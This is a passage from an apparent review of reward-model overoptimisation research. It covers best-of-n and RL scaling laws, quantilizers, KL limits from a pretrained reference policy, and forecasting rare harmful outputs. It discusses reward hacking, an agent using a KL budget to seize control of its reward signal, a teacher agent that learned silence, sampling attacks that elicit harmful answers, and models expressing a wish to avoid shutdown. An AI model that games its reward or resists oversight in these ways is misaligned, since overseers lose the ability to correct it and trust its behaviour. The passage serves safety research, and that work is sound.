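Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, so the curve beyond 6 nats was a real prediction. The formula puts break-even at four times the peak's distance in nats, so the data reach break-even only for a proxy whose gold score peaks below about 2.5 nats, roughly the best of 32 draws. The researchers describe gold scores that rise and then fall, but never state that one dropped below zero. The multiples of 4 and 7.4 come from the fitted formulas, and for most proxies the best-of-n multiple is an extrapolation.

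The formulas cannot hold indefinitely. Gao and colleagues note that the second term in each implies an unbounded loss in the limit. But as n grows, best-of-n settles on the output with the highest proxy score, and that output has a finite gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Whether true reward falls below zero affects how the decline can be explained. If errors are independent of the outcome, selection cannot push average true reward below its starting value, so a fall below zero under best-of-n would show that the errors depend on the outcome.

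Gao and colleagues already suspect such dependence because independent, normally distributed errors would not produce the decline. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave better results with both methods. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and further from the starting model. More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did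 not improve it.

The researchers also compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the usual one. The larger policy gained less between its start and its peak because it began with better answers. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The gain alone would make the larger policy look less successful, although it performed better overall.

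Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

A KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL. It only made training settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

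Gao and colleagues expect more from collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the proxy. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the invented case, a single round of reinforcement learning out to 118 nats ends at a gold score of zero. Four rounds over the same total distance end at about 2.26, because each round stops before its peak and the next begins from the improved policy. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a retrained proxy is as good near the new policy as the first was near the old one. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

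### The same decline with human judges

The best-known evidence from human judges predates the gold-model experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries, rather than the starting model's, averaged 0. To see how far they could optimise against an early version of the reward model before the summaries got worse, they trained several policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

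Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preferences fell below the reward model's predictions and eventually moved in the opposite direction. Stiennon and colleagues show samples from a policy 250 nats from its supervised starting model, whereas the policies they trained against their final reward models were 14 and 18 nats away. They describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still roughly faithful to the posts. They give no preference rate for this policy in the text, but it was very probably below the starting model's.

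The same study measured how often automatic scores matched labellers' preferences before and after optimisation. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, matched them on about 57 per cent of pairs of summaries from the supervised models. This fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on pairs from a model trained with human feedback.

The larger reward model's agreement fell too, from 70 to 62 per cent. Part of that fall reflects lower agreement among the labellers themselves, which dropped from 71 to 60 per cent, presumably because the better summaries were harder to tell apart. Even so, a developer who checks a proxy only on the starting model's outputs cannot assume that it will be as accurate after optimisation.

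### How often true reward falls in small environments

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in environments small enough to solve exactly, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, from close copies of the true reward to unrelated ones. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

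The 19.3 per cent figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real training runs fail. It also counts falls from the peak, not falls below the start, which here is the uniformly random policy. A policy can therefore be among the 19.3 per cent and still be far better than random. Karwowski and colleagues set 0 on their scale at the worst possible policy, rather than the random one, and 1 at the best.

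Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward rises steadily in one direction across it. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a first step from the interior in the proxy's direction also raises true reward. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

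For example, a water agent divides its time among three pump settings: slow, fast and off. Their proxy values are 2, 3 and -5, respectively. In the first case, the true values are 3, 1 and -4. In the second, fast pumping damages the pipes, and the true values are 5, -1 and -4.

| Stage | Slow / fast / off | Proxy reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
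| Agent reaches the edge | 47% / 53% / 0% | 2.53 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| Full optimisation | 0% / 100% / 0% | 3 | 1 | -1 |

The agent moves in the direction of steepest increase, so it first cuts the time the pumps are off, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. When that time reaches zero, the only way left to raise the proxy is to replace slow pumping with fast pumping. True reward then falls in both cases, but it ends below the random policy only in the second. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 23 degrees in the first case and about 47 degrees in the second.

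Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for a designer who can put an upper limit on the angle. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below a threshold, which is the sine of that limit times the proxy's steepest possible slope. Here the gain per unit drops from 6.2 to 0.7 at the edge. With a limit of 23 degrees, the threshold is 2.4, so the agent stops at the edge, which is its best point.

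The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it often stopped too soon. On average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Whether KL still predicts the loss

KL from the starting model predicts true reward reasonably well for one optimisation method and one proxy, but poorly when either changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

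Other researchers have tried to make the proxy more robust. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several reward models and tested them against a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done. A newer approach is to train a pessimistic reward model to give low scores where the data do not support high ones.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, begin with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

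1. They draw several responses to each prompt and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. They compare the scores of these winners with the scores of a reference policy's responses.
3. They adjust the reward model to narrow that gap, while penalising it for wrong predictions on the human comparisons.

The penalty in the third step keeps the reward model from lowering the scores of good responses that the data support. The reference policy sets the reward's zero point, which comparisons don't determine.

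On the Reddit summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model beat human-written ones 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent for the ordinary model. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy using PPO without a KL penalty. It moved far from the distribution of the training data but performed as well as or better than leading alternatives, so a large KL divergence doesn't necessarily make a policy much worse.

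However, the rise from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent compares two reward models, so it does not measure how much either adds to the starting policy. The method's theoretical guarantee also applies only to policies whose responses are represented in the preference data.

The amount of preference data also changes the useful range of KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives two ceilings on the gain over the starting policy, assuming that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K). A policy that learns from M comparisons can gain at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second ceiling holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy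 has no information about the rest.

The lower of the two ceilings applies. With p at one in a thousand and 300,000 comparisons, the ceilings meet at about 6.4 nats, and moving further from the starting model beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would move the meeting point up by only 2.3 nats and raise that ceiling by about 17 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noiseless labels. This fitted clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0 against 99.2 per cent).

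The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The experiments did not use human preferences or train a policy. The formula gives the best achievable gain, but not the speed of the decline after the peak.

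Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare optimisation methods. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, which adds KL without adding optimisation. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially, as in the theorem on heavy-tailed rewards. A developer who changes the reward model or training method therefore needs to check against trusted judgements that the KL limit is still safe.

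## Closeness to the pretrained model as a safety limit

Developers can rarely measure true utility while they train a system, so many limit how far it may move from a trusted starting policy. They intend the limit to keep the system about as safe as that policy. The limit is less reliable than it sounds because a rare event can become much more likely even when the distance looks negligible, and the starting policy may itself do harm on rare occasions.

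### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with an exact guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might contain the actions open to a person, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates that person. As q approaches 0, it becomes an optimiser limited to actions the person might take.

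The guarantee has a two-line proof. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does.

1. Discarding all but the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives: expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

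Suppose one in 1,000 of the pump schedules the city's engineers might choose would burst a water main. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing such a schedule, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10 chance. At q = 0.001 there is no guarantee, because if the harmful schedules have the highest proxy rewards, the quantilizer picks one of them every time.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An output can be chosen only if the model draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n times its reference probability. Choosing the best of ten outputs therefore raises expected harm at most tenfold, even if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

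Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the proxy can only overrate actions. A strategy that raises any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q could lose more, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. If the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, this guarantee fails, and Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, half of the trusted actions might have a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100, so that the engineers do no harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, argues that this model suits a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have vast consequences in either direction. It leaves open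 whether some narrower tasks meet Taylor's condition.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a version of Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and true performance was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can score indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true performance than an agent trained on the proxy in all three tasks. But only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 in a hopping-robot task did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would help.

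MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are another weakness of the method. If the water agent picks each of six successive actions from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become 10^6 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A harmful sequence that the engineers would follow once in a million cases could then occur every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in finite environments and gives an efficient algorithm.

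The choice of distribution matters more than the considerations above. A pretrained model that sabotages one session in eleven is a poor substitute for a trusted engineer, because a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could select only sabotage.

### The same change under three limits

A quantilizer caps the ratio of new to old probability for each action. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the new probabilities. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself with the same weights, then subtracts 1. Suppose training raises the probability of one event from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales all other probabilities down slightly.

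- The probability ratio is 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000.
- The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, as in the example of heavy-tailed errors.
- The chi-squared divergence is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 - 1, or about 100.

A developer who limits KL would hardly notice this change, while a quantilizer would need a q of one in 10,000 to permit it. The gap widens for rarer events. These are the four changes that each added 20 to the expected reward when the error had the tail 1/x²:

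| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | KL in nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.011 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 0.0013 | 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.00015 | 100 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the chi-squared divergence stays at 100. The tail 1/x² is the boundary case, because its variance is only just infinite. When the variance is finite, a chi-squared limit restricts the reward, since the average cannot rise by more than the standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With tails heavier than 1/x², the chi-squared divergence can also shrink to zero, and only the cap on the ratio still limits the reward.

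The limits also differ in how much harm they permit. If a harmful event has a probability of one in a million under the pretrained model, a KL limit of 1 nat lets that probability rise to 9.5 per cent, and a chi-squared limit of 1 lets it rise to about one in 1,000. A cap that lets no probability more than double keeps it to two in a million.

### When the reference policy only imitates the trusted one

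All of these limits are measured from a policy that people trust, but developers usually have only a model trained to imitate trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit measured from this imitative model may not keep the system's behaviour close to that of the trusted people.

Suppose a careful engineer never opens the emergency floodgate. A model trained on the engineer's records still gives that action a probability of one in a million, because the records don't cover every situation and so can't rule it out. Training penalises a model heavily for ruling out something the engineer then does, but barely at all for leaving a little probability on something the engineer never does. The KL divergence from the engineer to the model is only 0.000001 nats.

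Reinforcement learning now produces an agent that opens the floodgate one time in a hundred. The agent's divergence from the model is about 0.08 nats, which looks safe, but its divergence from the engineer is infinite because it sometimes does something the engineer never would. This can happen because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cohen and colleagues prove that even if the trusted policy and the new policy are both within ε of the imitator, however small ε is, the new policy can be infinitely far from the trusted one.

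Their main theorem describes how an optimiser could exploit this leftover probability. It concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight. After the imitator has observed people acting for a while, an agent acts under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator.

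Theorem 1 considers any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible expected reward, according to the imitator's own predictions, at a small total KL divergence for the rest of the agent's life. In bits, the divergence is at most the combined length of:

- a program that computes the reward
- a program that recognises E
- a program for a number that encodes how much reward the policy must reach
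- a fixed amount of code to search for such a policy.

The proof adds a clause to every program the imitator considers. Each modified copy behaves exactly like the original until E happens, then follows the reward-seeking policy that the search found. Because E has never happened, the copy has predicted the data as well as the original. If the clause takes L bits, the copy therefore keeps at least 1/2^L of the original's weight. After E, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a share of at least 1/2^L, so an agent that adopts this policy is at most L bits from the imitator.

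The limit covers a whole lifetime, so the divergence per action can be tiny. If the clause takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693 nats, which averages 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. The theorem doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved. It becomes worrying if we also assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

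More training data barely helps. The amount of data is not in the bound and matters only because a longer record makes simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record's length n increases, the complexity of the simplest event that will later occur for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Such functions include log n, log log n and any longer chain of logarithms. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

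Cohen and colleagues still consider KL a much better measure than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, the agent could move 1 per cent of its probability onto whichever action has the highest expected reward, even if a perfect copy of the trusted person would never take that action. A finite KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions to which the copy gives zero probability.

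### A language model that learned to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student by writing the teacher's lines. The original model wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive another model judged the reply to be. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

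The researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per conversation, instead of adding a KL penalty. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. The budgets were ordinary in size, similar to how far Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policies had moved.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then usually sent an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The first few empty lines used most of the 20 nats. After those, the original model gave a high probability to more empty lines, so continuing added little divergence. Agents allowed only 10 nats could not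 keep the whole conversation silent, but they used almost all of their allowance moving towards silence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat version in 88.7 per cent of pairs and to the 10-nat version in 84.7 per cent. It also judged the original to be more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat version in 96.0 per cent of pairs.

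With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats raises that to once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the model's training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from human behaviour than from the model, as the theory predicts. However, this is their judgement about the training data, which they did not measure.

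When the researchers lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A developer who watches only the divergence per token could therefore mistake a complete change of behaviour for a small one.

### How much depends on ideal imitation

The triangle inequality fails for any imitator, but the size of the bound in Theorem 1 and the proof that more data hardly improves it apply only to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. A real network doesn't keep a modified copy of every program with a guaranteed share of the weight, so it might give a simple but inhuman behaviour far less probability than the theorem requires, or far more. The theorem also shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, and current training methods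 may be too weak to find it.

Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of very careful, open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises there could also arise in better predictors. Their experiment supports part of the argument, because the optimiser found a simple behaviour, silence, that the pretrained model had not ruled out, and exploited it while staying close to that model. But the theory also assumes that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they follow from a short rule for maximising reward. Silence was simple for other reasons, and the researchers state that they did not verify this assumption.

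One proposed imitator is more cautious about what the person might do. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

| Action | First model of the engineer | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
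| Schedule A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Schedule B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open the floodgate | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.10 |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer does. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the engineer, so limiting the first also limits the second. In theory, the agent asks for help less and less often, because the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time.

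Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, and no developer has trained a leading language model this way. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent a system from performing at the highest level.

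### Reward hacking as a fall below the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses the reference policy to define reward hacking. A proxy, in this definition, is a reward that correlates positively with true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy.

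The first condition excludes rewards that never tracked the goal. In their traffic simulator, a few automated cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true reward depends on everyone's travel time. Average speed is a good proxy while people drive normally. But an agent that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive.

The second condition makes the reference policy the baseline. In the water example, the trained system scored 0.56 and its pretrained model scored 0.55, so the trained system did not count as reward hacking, although most of the rise in its proxy reward was error. A system that scored 0.53 would count as reward hacking, even though the city would be better off with it than with no agent.

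Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, and r as the correlation between proxy and true reward,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain - √((1 - r²) × chi-squared divergence))

This is because the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can hack only the remainder, and the square root is the most it could gain from doing so at this divergence. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

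With an r of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations, true reward has gained at least (0.8 - 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If r is only 0.5, the lower limit is -0.13, so true reward may have fallen. The proxy gain cannot exceed the square root of the divergence, which is 1 here. To guarantee any improvement in true reward, a policy therefore has to achieve more than 60 per cent of the largest possible proxy gain when r is 0.8, and more than 95 per cent when r is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues note that optimising this lower limit may not raise it above zero. A developer also needs some measurements of true reward to estimate r.

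The divergence in this theorem compares two policies' occupancies, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions they choose in a given situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that acts over many steps. In a diabetes simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

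The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. In the chatbot test, a large reward model stands in for true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
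|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.33 | -1.15 | -0.93 |
| Pandemic | -12.26 | -29.57 | -12.20 | -10.24 | -2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -73.4 | -47.6 | -43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy. Chi-squared divergence was the best occupancy penalty everywhere except in the pandemic simulator, where KL divergence did better. These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because a developer who can't measure true reward has no sure way to find the best penalty strength.

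The pandemic results illustrate an objection to the whole approach, which is that a system kept close to a poor policy stays poor. Training on the true reward improved on the reference policy by 9.61, while the best penalised policy improved on it by 2.02, or 21 per cent as much. The corresponding figures were 84 per cent for traffic and 86 per cent for glucose. Part of the shortfall may come from the proxy, which leaves out the political downside of some decisions, but a policy kept close to a weak starting point could not have improved much with a better proxy either.

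The definition has the same limitation, because a system that improves on a poor reference policy does not count as reward hacking, even if the city would do better with no agent.

### Rare behaviour and repetition

A limit on distance also does nothing about harm that the reference policy already does. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million responses. Over a million independent responses, the chance of at least one case is

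1 - (1 - 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 = 0.63

If a pretrained model gives a harmful response once in a million times on average, three million responses have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, even if the model has not moved from its reference policy. If training had raised the rate tenfold, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 permits, a million responses would almost certainly include one.

A user who sends the same forbidden request 10,000 times and keeps the one useful answer is optimising the model's output through best-of-n sampling, with the user's own goal as the reward. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect with 313 harmful requests and five chat models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always produced its most likely next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully.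 After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0 per cent had received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

An automatic judge classified the answers, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 per cent of requests at least once in 10,000 samples, even if every answer were harmless. The percentages after 10,000 samples are therefore less certain than those for single answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

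### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

In deployment, the requests also vary, and most of the risk may come from a few unusual ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast this risk from a small test. The method assigns each request an elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are useful even if no response in the test was harmful, because a request with a one in 10,000 chance is more worrying than one with a one in a billion chance.

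The method then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of 10^-2.67 for 10,000 requests, and repeating the step gives 10^-1.78, or 1.7 per cent, for 100,000.

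Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the pretrained models behind them. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. The share within a factor of ten was 86 per cent when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of only the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

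The total risk could be high even if no single request was likely to succeed, because many small chances added up. The method also worked for less hostile use. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. They then forecast how likely the model would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of these instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 in probability.

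These forecasts depend on test requests resembling those in deployment, but deployment requests change as attackers adapt and users find new purposes. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, far short of the billions of requests that popular models receive. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have required a great many samples.

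Angell and colleagues address this last problem by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they create by altering its internal activations. If the unsafe version produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, they give that answer a weight of one thousandth. With this correction, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers from models without extended reasoning.

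They also found that innocent changes of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in 7.7 million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. The most effective of 25 paraphrases raised this to 28 per cent. The probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Estimates for many wordings were more useful. When the researchers split 7,725 paraphrases into two groups, estimates from the smaller group reliably predicted the worst cases in the larger one.

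OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated, but one behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7.

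The results also depend on the baseline. The simulation beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content. On average, however, it did no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Where rates changed by at least half, it beat that assumption in eight of eleven categories.

Simulation needs an enormous sample to find very rare behaviour. If an evaluator sees no cases in 100,000 independent conversations, they can rule out only rates above 0.003 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour, and about the detection threshold that Williams and colleagues used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism. It instead searches for prompts that make a model consume excessive resources,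 then estimates how common such cases are under ordinary prompts. The estimates varied substantially between models and sets of prompts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events precisely, and warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Developers may also want to see typical failures so that they can recognise and prevent them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing representative examples of rare behaviours, using simple text patterns as the behaviours. None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to the model's real distribution. No training method from earlier work did better than simply sampling until enough real examples turned up and then fine-tuning the model on them.

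## How safe pretrained models are before further training

In catastrophic Goodhart, heavy optimisation leaves true utility at the pretrained model's level. A limit on KL divergence is meant to keep a system's behaviour close to the pretrained model's, so in both cases the outcome is only as good as the pretrained model's behaviour.

In an early large-scale study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write test questions, then tested models that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback, including none. The pretrained models already tended to repeat users' stated views back to them, and further training did not remove this tendency. More training also made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down, so the pretrained models were not the least safe on every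 test.

### Getting answers from a model that only continues text

If an engineer asks a pretrained model how to raise the pressure in one part of the water network, the model may reply with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. If it answers, the answer depends on who seems to be writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character. A model therefore has a separate prior for each character.

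The AI assistant is one of the characters a pretrained model learns from its training text, which describes it inconsistently. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that real chatbots in the text are overwhelmingly well behaved, while experts writing about them dwell on their weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and power-seeking. A pretrained model might therefore continue the character as an honest assistant or as one that only pretends to be honest. Both would give the same answers during later training, which therefore could not correct the wrong choice. This is a conjecture about how models generalise, and the identical answers also make it hard to test.

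Pretrained models seem to imitate people well. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that they matched human behaviour better than their further-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. This supports using them as stand-ins for a human reference policy. But people also lie and take revenge, so a close match to human behaviour does not guarantee safety.

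One way to get comparable answers from pretrained models and trained assistants is to place each question between the words "Question:" and "Answer:", as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They acknowledge that a pretrained model still follows instructions poorly in this format, which makes the comparison less clean.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) wrote 240 unfinished sentences to use in place of questions. One was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Pretrained and trained models can both finish a sentence, so both get the same prompt. However, a trained assistant may take the "I" to be itself, while a pretrained model may take it to be a character in a crime novel.

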